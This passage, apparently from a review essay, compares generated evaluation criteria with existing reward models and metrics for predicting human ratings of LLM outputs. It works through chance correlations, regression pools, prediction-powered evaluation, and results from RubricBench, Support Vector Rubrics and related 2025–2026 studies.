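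Neither number marks the point where the mixed pool starts to predict better. On code suggestions, the only new task in the experiment, Ryan and colleagues mention an advantage for generated metrics at 10 and 20 ratings but not at 40. The advantage on product descriptions, with 57 ratings, was only 0.029. The curves levelled off at 80, but that doesn't show which pool is better.

A fixed limit also creates an unjustified jump. A team with 79 ratings gets no reward models and a team with 80 gets all of MetricBank, although chance correlations are practically the same size in both cases.

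The number of existing metrics matters as well as the number of ratings. If a team with 37 ratings added only the three general reward models, and all three were useless, their total squared weight would be 3/36, or about 0.08. That is about a third of the 0.24 that the default allows for all 19 metrics with 80 ratings. In the example above, R would be 0.62 with three useless metrics instead of 0.46 with 19. If the reward models did predict what travellers like, the team would benefit from adding them.

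### Does a smaller pool work better?

The selection counts support cutting the pool in this way. Only 22 of the 125 metrics that AutoMetrics selected in the main test with Qwen3-32B were existing ones, and 20 of those were reward models. On a task without references, only four of the 19 existing metrics are reward models, so random selection would pick them about a fifth of the time. With plenty of ratings, the regression evidently doesn't choose existing metrics at random. Removing the toxicity detectors and readability formulas from the pool would have lost very little.

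These counts don't show that chance correlations were the problem on small datasets. The 20 reward models seem to have come from the ten runs on chatbot answers and code suggestions, leaving at most two existing metrics for the other 15 runs. If the default removed MetricBank from the runs on travel plans and product descriptions, the counts aren't evidence of what happens when the regression has few ratings and can choose existing metrics. If MetricBank was still in the pool, the regression chose existing metrics for at most two of the 50 places on these tasks. Chance correlations would then rarely have led it to choose them, which would be evidence against the hypothesis.

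The search results give a more direct test. These are the values of τ on the development data for different k, the number of metrics that the search passes to the regression, always with the mixed pool and with at most five metrics in the final score:

| k | Travel plans | Product descriptions | Simplified sentences | Code suggestions | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.385 | 0.414 | 0.257 | 0.124 | 0.336 |
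| 10 | 0.371 | 0.469 | 0.245 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| 20 | 0.302 | 0.522 | 0.286 | 0.141 | 0.378 |
| 30 | 0.329 | 0.474 | 0.275 | 0.152 | 0.387 |

On travel plans, passing along five metrics worked better than passing along 30. Ryan and colleagues explain that the top five are often generated metrics, which leaves fewer existing ones that could correlate by chance. Any set of 30 must include at least 13 existing metrics, because there are only 17 generated ones.

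Product descriptions don't fit this explanation as well. They are also a new task with few ratings, but predictions there were worst with five metrics and best with 20. With k = 20, the mixed pool scored slightly higher than generated metrics alone (0.522 versus 0.503). At least three of those 20 were existing metrics, and they apparently didn't make the prediction worse. Product descriptions and simplified sentences both peaked at k = 20, although Ryan and colleagues describe travel plans as the only exception to a roughly linear rise with k.

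### One metric against twenty

It would help to know which metrics the mixed pool selected for travel plans when it did worse. Ryan and colleagues don't list them, but their comparison of how many metrics to keep gives a clue. These results also use the mixed pool and the development data:

| Metrics kept | Travel plans | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 ± 0.00 | 0.393 ± 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.302 ± 0.04 | 0.389 ± 0.02 |
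| 5 | 0.329 ± 0.02 | 0.387 ± 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.297 ± 0.05 | 0.358 ± 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.361 ± 0.02 | 0.350 ± 0.01 |

When the regression used only one metric, τ on travel plans was practically identical in all five runs. It probably picked the same existing metric every time, because the language model writes new criteria for each run and generated metrics would be unlikely to give such similar results. If so, this metric correlated more strongly with the 37 training ratings than any of the 17 generated metrics did, including the two judges that the program had fitted to those ratings. But on the development plans it scored 0.356, lower than the 0.433 for generated metrics alone.

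Five existing metrics together reached a τ of only 0.258, so adding the other four to the best one seems to have lowered τ by about 0.10. We would expect such a drop if the correlations of those four were mostly due to chance.

Even the 0.356 may have been luck. In the main test, the best existing metric was the one with the highest τ on the development data. That τ should be at least 0.356 if this reading is right, but the metric scored 0.074 on the test plans. The development set has at most 35 plans, so the other differences in the travel column, including the rise to 0.361 with 20 metrics, may also mean little.

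For chatbot answers, τ fell from 0.393 with one metric to 0.350 with 20, even though chance correlations are tiny with thousands of ratings. The drop likely happened because one-component PLS sets each metric's weight without accounting for what the other metrics already contribute.

Suppose a reward model has a true correlation of 0.6 with the ratings and a weaker metric has 0.2, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. PLS gives them weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.2, and the combined score has a correlation of

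R = (0.6² + 0.2²) / √(0.6² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

The reward model alone would have reached 0.6. With the best possible weights, the pair would reach 0.61, but the weaker metric's weight would have to be negative. So adding a metric can make the prediction worse even when its correlation is real and the team has unlimited ratings. This can happen with any weak metric that overlaps with a strong one, whether existing or generated.

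### Other explanations

Both tasks on which adding existing metrics made the prediction worse were new and had few ratings. The small number of ratings could be the reason, or existing metrics could be worse on these tasks however many ratings there are. Only the experiment with code suggestions varied the number of ratings on a new task, and code may not be typical, because programmers' decisions to accept a suggestion are a noisy signal and reward models predicted them relatively well.

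AutoMetrics also favours generated metrics because it deletes those with negative weights but keeps existing metrics with negative weights. A chance correlation is equally likely to be positive or negative, so this filter removes about half of the chance correlations among generated metrics and none among existing ones. Applying the filter to the 19 useless metrics in the example would reduce their total squared weight with 37 ratings from 0.53 to 0.26 and raise R from 0.46 to 0.53. The filter could therefore explain some of the apparent difference in noise. The team could apply it to reward models too.

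The filter can't detect positive correlations that are due to chance, though. In the airline experiment, Ryan and colleagues increased the pool to 20 single criteria and eight rubrics, and the filter removed two of the five selected metrics. If those two were selected by chance, some of the remaining three could have been too.

Another difference is that the program fits two of the generated metrics to the ratings. On travel plans, these two judges did better by themselves on the development data than the single criteria did. Adding existing metrics might push one of these judges out of the final five. If the mixed pool did worse for that reason, the result would be little evidence that written criteria are less noisy than reward models. A fairer comparison would leave out the fitted judges, or fit a reward model to the same 37 ratings.

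The mixed pool is also larger. For travel plans, the regression receives 30 metrics from the mixed pool, compared with 17 when it uses generated metrics alone. Adding 13 more generated criteria might have worsened the prediction just as much.

### Tests that could settle it

The test that takes the least compute is to add random metrics. A researcher could take the 17 generated metrics for the travel plans, add 19 columns of random numbers, run the regression and measure τ on new plans. Repeating this a thousand times would require no further calls to a language model. If τ fell by about 0.10 on average, chance correlations would be enough to explain the loss. If it hardly fell, the existing metrics must lower τ in some other way.

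Shuffling the ratings preserves the overlap among real metrics, which independent random columns don't reproduce. The researcher would keep all the metric scores, randomly reassign the 37 ratings among the plans, and record the strongest correlation between any existing metric and the shuffled ratings. Repeating this many times shows how strong a correlation chance alone produces in this pool. If a reward model's correlation with the real ratings doesn't clearly exceed that level, the team has no good reason to include it.

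For generated metrics, the shuffle has to come before the language model sees the good and bad examples. Otherwise the criteria and the fitted judges will still contain information from the real ratings. The test therefore takes more compute, because each shuffle needs new criteria and new judge scores.

A researcher could separate the effect of a task's novelty from the effect of the number of ratings by drawing many samples of 37 ratings from the code suggestions and chatbot answers, then testing every result on thousands of other outputs. The experiment with 5 to 640 ratings came close to this, but it would need more new tasks. Ryan and colleagues report no tests with random metrics or shuffled ratings, so their hypothesis is plausible but unproven.

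### Correcting a metric with a few ratings

A team can also use an imperfect metric without including it in a regression. Prediction-powered evaluation uses a small number of human ratings to correct the average score that a metric gives to a large number of outputs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this method to estimate how much better one system is than another. Comparing systems is a different problem from ranking individual travel plans, but the team would face it when deciding whether to release a new version of its planner.

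Suppose both versions answer the same 840 requests, and people rate both answers for 40 of them. For each request, take the new version's score minus the old version's. The estimate of the true difference in human ratings is

δ = λ × M_unrated + (H_rated − λ × M_rated)

H_rated is the average difference in human ratings on the 40 rated requests. M_rated and M_unrated are the average differences in metric scores on those same 40 requests and on the 800 unrated ones. The number λ controls how much the metric counts.

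Suppose people rate the new version 0.30 points higher on the 40 requests. The metric scores it 0.50 higher on those 40, but only 0.20 higher on the other 800. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.20 + (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.15. The estimate drops from 0.30 to 0.15 because the metric indicates that the 40 requests happened to suit the new version.

If λ is fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even when the metric is badly biased, because the bias appears in both metric terms and cancels out. With the best choice of λ, the variance is

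var(δ) = (σ²/L) × (1 − r² × U/(L + U))

where L and U are the numbers of rated and unrated requests, σ² is the variance of the human differences, and r is the correlation between the human and metric differences. If r = 0.5, the 40 ratings are worth about 52. If r = 0, the best λ is zero and the metric makes no difference. A negative correlation is as useful as a positive one, because r is squared.

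Gao and colleagues tested this on six datasets from WMT, the translation competition, with 20 to 200 human-scored inputs and 800 unscored ones. They drew 1,000 samples for each setting. Without human correction, the 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA, an LLM judge, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals somewhat, though MetricX, a newer translation metric, helped much more.

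Chance correlation is still a problem because in practice the team has to estimate λ from the same few ratings. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard significance test could produce too many false positives when the human sample was small. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, was more reliable but detected fewer real differences. Gao and colleagues tested the method only on translation, where researchers have spent two decades improving the metrics, so the savings could be smaller for travel plans.

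Choosing among metrics raises the same problem. Gao and colleagues rank metrics by the average squared correlation r² over all pairs of systems, which is roughly the share of human ratings that a metric saves. If a team compared 19 metrics unrelated to human preference on 37 requests, the best one would appear, by chance, to save about 13% of the ratings but actually save none. It is safer to choose one plausible metric beforehand, such as a general reward model.

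Existing metrics have an advantage here that they don't have in the regression. The correction works only if the metric scores the rated outputs the same way as the unrated ones. A judge whose prompt contains some of the rated plans and their scores will look more accurate on those plans than it is on others, so the correction will be too small. An existing reward model avoids this problem because it predates the team's ratings. To correct a fitted judge, a team with 37 ratings would have to fit it on some of them and keep the rest for the correction.

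## Do studies on other tasks give the same answer?

AutoMetrics covers only three new tasks, and two of them have 100 rated outputs or fewer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have far more human judgments, but in most of them a language model writes a new rubric for every request, often without seeing any human judgments. In AutoMetrics, the model writes criteria once for the whole task, after reading outputs that people rated high and low.

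### Pairs chosen to mislead

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested evaluators on 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. (This is a different team from the one that audited captioning metrics.) The pairs cover chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety, and come from three existing collections, including HelpSteer3, a successor to the HelpSteer2 data in AutoMetrics.

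The researchers kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways: (1) the request had several requirements, some of them unstated; (2) the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted, or more confident in tone; or (3) LLM judges' reasoning about the pair contained at least two kinds of error.

For each request, two experts independently wrote a rubric of yes/no questions without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. For example, a rubric for a walking tour for elderly people should include questions about rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them.

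| Evaluator | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three older reward models | 47.1–50.3% |
| Three reward models that write out their reasoning | 44.6–50.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 without a rubric | 38.8–40.2% |
| LLM judges with generated rubrics | 45.2–58.1% |
| LLM judges with the experts' rubrics | 80.6–85.3% |

The best generated rubrics beat the best of the older reward models by about eight points. But the judges differ too, so Zhang and colleagues also changed only the rubric and kept the judge the same:

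| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

For five of the seven judges, a generated rubric added only 1.6 to 4.4 points. With 1,147 pairs, the 95% margin of error for a single result is about ±2.9 points, so some of these gains could be due to chance. Even without a rubric, Gemini-3-Flash beat every older reward model, so much of the apparent advantage of generated rubrics over reward models comes from using a strong judge.

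The choice of pairs also puts reward models at a disadvantage, because the worse answer is often longer or more neatly formatted, and a model that has learned to favour such answers will do badly. Plain judges were affected at least as much, since GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2%, well below chance. These results don't show how accurate reward models would be on ordinary pairs.

### What the generated rubrics left out

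Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare the experts' criteria with the generated ones to find out why the experts' rubrics did so much better. Two criteria matched only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria (the recall). The share of generated criteria that matched nothing in the experts' rubric, which the researchers call the hallucination rate, was 54% to 76%.

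"Hallucination" is a harsh word for this, because even a sensible criterion counts as hallucinated if the experts left it out or worded it more narrowly. The matching also agreed with a human annotator on only 79% of a sample of 200.

Longer rubrics don't solve the problem. One method, OpenRubric, generated about 15 criteria per request. Roughly four of them matched an expert's criterion, and together they covered less than half of the experts' rubric.

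In one example, a user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric favoured the response that asked for the rate, while the generated rubric favoured one that assumed 3% and did the calculation. The experts' preference matches the human label here, but not every user would want to be asked for more details. The traveller going to Yangzhou gave 2 out of 5 to a reply that only asked how long they would stay.

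People had trouble with the generated rubrics too. On 100 of the pairs, two annotators picked the preferred response 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics but only 61% with generated ones, so the problem is more in the criteria than in the judge's ability to apply them. The experts' rubrics show how well a judge could do with the right criteria, but someone has to write one for each request, which removes much of the benefit of automatic evaluation.

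### A newer reward model

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a newer reward model on the same pairs, and the advantage over reward models disappeared. The newer model has 8 billion parameters and comes from the Skywork series, which also includes one of the reward models in MetricBank.

| Evaluator | Chat | Instructions | Science and maths | Code | Safety | All pairs |
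|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 63.0% | 69.4% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 77.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no rubric | 53.1% | 66.1% | 69.6% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.4, generated rubric | 55.9% | 71.0% | 65.6% | 60.1% | 51.2% | 60.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, generated rubric | 55.2% | 70.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% | 50.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, generated rubric | 54.7% | 69.4% | 64.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 59.0% |

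Skywork and the generated rubrics are too close in overall accuracy to tell which is better. Skywork did better on chat and safety, and the rubrics did better on science, maths and code. Safety accounts for only 80 pairs. Without them, Skywork's accuracy would be about 59.8%, and GPT-5.4 with generated rubrics would score about 61.0%.

Sun and colleagues also compared five judges with and without generated rubrics. The judges averaged 57.3% with rubrics and 57.4% without. Two improved, by 3.8 and 7.9 points, and three got worse, by 1.4 to 6.1 points. In *C2*, another 2026 study, a reasoning reward model fell from 55.0% to 52.8% when it used rubrics it had written itself.

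The comparison depends heavily on the prompt, as GPT-4o-mini's scores show. Without a rubric, it scored 40.2% in the first study and 56.1% in the second, on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues asked it for a verdict directly, while Sun and colleagues asked it to reason first and ignore length. This 16-point difference is much larger than the 6.5 points it gained from a generated rubric in the first study. In the second, a generated rubric lowered its accuracy to 51.8%.

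On benchmarks whose pairs weren't chosen to be misleading in this way, the reward model was much more accurate than the judge with generated rubrics. Sun and colleagues averaged accuracy over the 12 parts of three general benchmarks for reward models. Skywork scored 90.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with generated rubrics. The judge with generated rubrics beat Skywork at checking precise instructions (70.2% to 64.1%) and on one of the maths tests.

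### Criteria learned from 36,000 comparisons

The main result in *Support Vector Rubrics* is that criteria a program learned from human preferences scored 82.8% on RubricBench, close to the 83.1% that the experts' rubrics scored with the same judge.

The method starts with pairs of responses for which human preferences are known. A language model reads both responses and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred one satisfies better. The program merges near-duplicates into a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For each criterion, an LLM judge decides whether responses A and B pass, and which is better. The score z_i starts at 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 otherwise. The program then adds 0.25 if A is better or subtracts 0.25 if B is better. Scores range from −1.25 to 1.25, and a positive score favours A.

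A small neural network reads the words of the request and gives each criterion a relevance α_i, which is zero for most of them. Each criterion also has a general weight w_i that is the same for all requests. The combined score is

F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + α_M w_M z_M

where M is the number of criteria in the bank. The program adjusts the relevances and weights to make

log(1 + e^−F)

as small as possible on average, with A as the response that people preferred. This is how developers commonly train reward models, with F in place of the difference r(A) − r(B).

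Suppose a student asks for a cheap trip, and the program compares plans A and B on two criteria. The first is staying within the budget, with αw = 0.8. Only A passes, and the judge rates it higher, so z = 1.25. The second is giving addresses, with αw = 0.4. Both plans pass, but the judge rates B higher, so z = −0.25. Then F = 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9, which the reward-model formula converts to a probability of about 71% that people prefer A.

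After each round of training, the program looks for pairs it gets wrong or barely gets right. A language model writes plausible but worse alternatives to the preferred responses in these pairs, then proposes new criteria to distinguish the preferred responses from the alternatives. After three rounds, the bank of criteria no longer changes. For each new request, the program chooses six criteria before seeing any responses.

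The weights matter more than any other component Sun and colleagues tested. When they gave the six chosen criteria equal weight, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, only about three points above the Skywork reward model. Most of the method's lead over Skywork therefore depends on the learned weights.

The program learned this from HelpSteer3, one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed comparisons that shared text with the test benchmarks, which left 36,591, and held out 5% of those for development. The removal makes it less likely that the program had memorised the test pairs, but the training and test data can still share kinds of requests and raters' habits, so the result isn't evidence about a new task.

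The criteria are also less specific than the method's design suggests. Science, maths and code make up almost half of RubricBench, but across the whole benchmark the program selected science and maths criteria only twice and code criteria 32 times. It apparently judged most of these pairs by general qualities. Of the 159 code criteria in the bank, 118 are about format. In one failure, a user asked for a polished self-introduction, but the learned criteria ranked a neat list of suggestions above the revised text.

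The learned criteria and the experts' rubrics disagreed on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. The program evidently found criteria that differed from the experts' but worked about as well on these data.

Once trained, such a bank is an existing metric for any later task. The travel team could use it much as it would use a published reward model, except that the team could read the criteria.

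### Reports written by research agents

Research agents search the web and write long reports, which is closer to a new task. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 pairs of reports, with both reports in a pair answering the same question. They removed reports with obvious errors and kept only the two best for each question, so the choices were difficult. At least three experts then judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

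The existing method in this study is a fixed rubric that people had written for research reports in general. It picked the experts' choice 48.8% of the time. The test set has about 565 pairs, which gives a margin of roughly ±4 points, so the fixed rubric did no better than guessing. These are the results for the other methods:

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the reports without a rubric | 59.9% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
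| A new rubric for each question, from a prompt | 60.8% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Rubric writer trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | – | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Rubric writer trained on experts' preferences | – | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| The same, with an added reward for rubric quality | – | 65.2% | 65.7% |

For GPT-5, writing a rubric made almost no difference. Training on the experts' preferences helped more. During training, the model writes several weighted rubrics for a question, and an LLM judge scores both reports on every criterion. A rubric earns a reward of 1 if its weighted average is higher for the report the experts preferred and −1 otherwise, and the model learns to write more rubrics like the successful ones. The quality reward in the last row comes from a judge that rates the rubric itself.

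Lv and colleagues argue that 65.7% is close to the practical limit, because two experts agreed on only 71.4% of pairs. This would be the limit if the experts always agreed on some pairs and effectively tossed a coin on the rest. But suppose every pair was equally clear, and each expert independently chose the better report with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714

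which gives p ≈ 0.83. The majority of three would choose the better report with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%, and a perfect evaluator would match the majority that often. The real limit is probably somewhere between 71% and 92%, so there may be a lot of room for improvement.

The study is good evidence that a fixed rubric can fail on a new kind of output. It is weaker evidence about existing metrics in general, because the researchers didn't test a reward model. Their rubric writer also learned from about 4,500 comparisons, far more than the travel team has.

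### Rewriting a text in someone's style

Existing metrics did better than generated criteria on personalised style in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026). The task is to rewrite one text in the style of another. In each of ten languages, three people rated the rewrites for style, factual accuracy, usability and leakage, which is content carried over from the text that supplied the style.

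The researchers compared 11 older metrics, which compare spelling, wording or embeddings, with 21 LLM judges, which use prompts the researchers wrote. None of the criteria were generated.

Jangra and de Wynter trained a regression to predict the human ratings from each metric and measured its mean absolute error on held-out rewrites (MAE_m). They compared this with the error from always predicting the average rating (MAE₀) and a human annotator's error in predicting the other annotators' ratings (MAE_H):

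Ψ = (MAE₀ − MAE_m) / (MAE₀ − MAE_H)

A Ψ of 0 means that the metric adds nothing to the average rating, and 1 means that it predicts as well as a human annotator. These are some of the averages over the languages:

| Metric | Style | Factual accuracy | Leakage | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, an embedding metric | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.73 | – |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
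| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Text-overlap and embedding metrics combined | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.74 | – |
| All LLM judges combined | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| All metrics combined | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

LaBSE, which dates from 2020, predicted style slightly better than any single judge, as did a simple measure of word-for-word copying. Without the regression, LaBSE's average correlation with the style ratings was only 0.07, because strongly negative correlations in Frisian and Japanese largely cancelled out the positive ones in most languages. The regression fitted the right direction for each language.

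LaBSE's average combines very different scores, though. For style, its Ψ was 0 in English and 1 in Filipino. The annotators agreed less with one another in Filipino, which makes it easier for a metric to match a human.

Adding the older metrics to the judges raised Ψ from 0.71 to 0.78 for style and from 0.70 to 0.79 for leakage. These metrics were unlikely to produce the mostly irrelevant scores that can hurt AutoMetrics on travel plans, because they compared each rewrite with its source or with the text that supplied the style. The travel team has no such text to compare its plans with.

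Jangra and de Wynter fitted each regression to only about 160 rewrites. Of the 16 regression methods they tried with all the metrics, ordinary least squares was among the worst because it overfitted. The best averaged the predictions of 300 decision trees with partly random splits. Trees can therefore be a reasonable choice for a small sample, even though XGBoost, which also uses trees, failed on AutoMetrics' product descriptions and travel plans.

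### Checklists that train better but predict worse

The title of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) refers to training a language model, which is different from predicting human preference. The title alone therefore doesn't show that generated criteria predict preference better.

Viswanathan and colleagues had a language model write a checklist of weighted yes/no questions for each of 130,000 user requests. It wrote the questions by listing the ways that sample responses of varying quality could fail. An LLM judge scored new responses on every question, with help from small programs for exact checks, such as whether a keyword appears. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-scoring responses. For comparison, they repeated the training with preferences from two reward models and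 from the same judge without a checklist.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
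| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks measure how well a model follows explicit instructions, and checklists gave the best result on all three. The other two give the model general requests and compare its answers with another model's. Skywork gave the best results on both, by a large margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists were the only source of preferences that improved the model on every benchmark. However, programs or LLM judges score these benchmarks, so the results don't directly measure what people prefer.

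Viswanathan and colleagues tested the scores themselves on RewardBench, which has labels for the better response in each pair. Here the reward models mostly won:

| Evaluator | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| ArmoRM | 76.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Checklists | 80.7% | 71.4% | 88.5% |

On ordinary chat, checklists scored 90.0% and ArmoRM 96.9%. The checklists in this test may have been weaker than those used for training, because the language model wrote them without seeing any responses. In a separate training experiment, checklists written this way gave worse results on IFEval and FollowBench but about the same result on InFoBench.

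Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier findings that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it trains another model. The RewardBench results are therefore more relevant to a team that wants to rank outputs, and the training results are more relevant to a team that wants its model to follow detailed instructions.

### Compared with AutoMetrics

These studies agree with AutoMetrics most clearly about chatbot answers. Existing metrics beat generated ones on HelpSteer2, and Skywork beat generated rubrics on the chat pairs in RubricBench and on general benchmarks.

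The studies also agree that criteria written without human judgments do little to improve a capable judge. DnA-Eval, which uses such criteria, didn't reliably beat the plain judge in the AutoMetrics tests. Rubrics made no difference on average for the five judges that Sun and colleagues tested, and almost none for GPT-5 on research reports. Criteria fitted to human preferences did much better, but they needed thousands of comparisons. AutoMetrics suggests that 37 or 57 ratings are enough, but the larger studies don't confirm this.

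The style study used about 160 rewrites, twice AutoMetrics' limit of 80, so it fits the finding that existing metrics can improve a mixed pool once there are enough ratings. It also shows that older metrics can still be useful on a new task if there is a relevant text to compare the output with.

On code tasks, the results conflict. Existing metrics did slightly better than generated criteria on code suggestions in AutoMetrics, but generated rubrics beat Skywork by seven to nine points on the code pairs in RubricBench. The human judgments also differed, since AutoMetrics used programmers' decisions to accept or reject a suggestion while they worked, whereas RubricBench used comparisons of two responses.

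None of the other studies repeats AutoMetrics' central comparison. Developers design general reward models for requests like those in RubricBench, so it isn't a new task in Ryan and colleagues' sense. The study of research reports includes no reward model, and the style study includes no generated criteria. The evidence that generated criteria beat reward models on new tasks with few ratings still comes from AutoMetrics' product descriptions and travel plans.

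## What decides whether a generated criterion works?

On those two tasks, the format of a generated metric made a large difference. With Qwen3-32B, τ on the development data ranged across formats from 0.145 to 0.343 for product descriptions and from 0.298 to 0.558 for travel plans. These ranges are wider than the gaps between generated and existing metrics on the same tasks (0.114 and 0.175).

### Eight formats

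Ryan and colleagues compared the four formats in their default mix with four others: Python code, a fine-tuned model, G-Eval and Prometheus. In G-Eval, a judge model follows written steps, and the result is the average of the scores from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 20% to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the result is 4.1. Prometheus, a model trained for judging with rubrics, applies the generated rubric.

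| Format | Qwen3-32B, all tasks | Qwen3-32B, shared tasks | GPT-4o-mini, shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with rated examples | 0.323 | 0.445 | 0.403 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.287 | 0.428 | 0.474 |
| Single criterion | 0.281 | 0.419 | 0.444 |
| Rubric, applied by Prometheus | 0.276 | 0.394 | 0.417 |
| Rubric | 0.263 | 0.396 | 0.458 |
| G-Eval | 0.206 | 0.342 | 0.430 |
| Python code | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.241 |
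| Fine-tuned model | 0.108 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

The first column gives the published averages, which count EvalGen twice because its two rows are identical. Counting it once changes no average by more than about 0.006. The other columns count it once and cover only the 11 combinations of task and rating that Ryan and colleagues ran with both models. (The fine-tuned model has results for nine of them.)

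The judge with rated examples did best with Qwen3-32B, mostly because of familiar tasks. It beat single criteria by 0.063 on the 22 familiar combinations and by 0.013 on the eight new ones. With GPT-4o-mini it came sixth because its τ was exactly zero in all five runs on one rating of a data-analysis assistant, as would happen if the judge gave every output the same score. Without that rating, it would have come first, at 0.443.

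The averages also understate how well the criteria work when used together. The program wrote ten per run, and the table seems to give their average τ one at a time. A criterion about lodging can predict only part of a traveller's opinion, while the judge with examples is meant to predict all of it. If ten criteria each correlate with the ratings at 0.281 and with one another at 0.60, the earlier formula for combining metrics gives about 0.35, compared with 0.323 for the judge.

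The average for Prometheus leaves out ten combinations, many of them difficult. On the 20 combinations where all three formats have results, single criteria averaged 0.313, ordinary rubrics 0.286 and rubrics applied by Prometheus 0.279. So neither the extra detail in a rubric nor a specialised judge helped Qwen3-32B's criteria.

Code is useful for qualities that a program can count. On the verbosity of chatbot answers in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, it scored 0.290, the best of the five cheap formats. On HelpSteer2 verbosity, it scored 0.224, just behind rubrics at 0.234. On helpfulness, it scored only about 0.07 on both datasets. The judge with examples scored much higher than code even on verbosity (0.406 and 0.432), but it needs a model call for every output.

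On product descriptions, rated examples did worse than any other format with both models, possibly because of the data. The examples were labeled only "good" or "bad", which gives the judge less information than a rating from 1 to 5, and they were so long that the prompt in one run had room for only four.

### Changing the judge

Ryan and colleagues warn that a metric loses accuracy when another model applies it, but they don't say how much. In their results, GPT-4o-mini beat Qwen3-32B by about 0.06 on the shared tasks when each model applied its own rubrics. When Prometheus applied both sets, GPT-4o-mini's rubrics were about 0.02 better. Most of GPT-4o-mini's advantage therefore seems to come from applying the rubrics rather than writing them, but this is a rough guess, and differences this small could be chance.

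In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested whether criteria written by one model carry over to others. They had five models write criteria and score texts with them, then gave the criteria written by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B to the other models. For replies in casual conversation, the scores from different models mostly agreed. With Llama's criteria, the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. With GPT-4o's, they were similar for coherence but lower for humour (0.20 to 0.59) and politeness (0.30 to 0.38).

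For summaries of biomedical articles, the correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.45. Even "accuracy" meant different things in practice, with correlations from −0.15 to 0.20. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect".

Part of this disagreement comes from the models' own inconsistency. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the biomedical summaries with and without examples in the prompt had a correlation of only 0.25. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.53.

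Models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. Siro and colleagues compared the models with human raters using the criteria that came with each dataset. Correlations were between 0.77 and 0.82 for conversation, but between −0.09 and 0.30 for biomedical summaries. The models evidently had trouble judging specialised facts, no matter who had written the criteria. For the travel team, scores for local culture may change less from one judge to another than scores for feasibility, which depends on distances and opening hours.

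### Do stronger models write better criteria?

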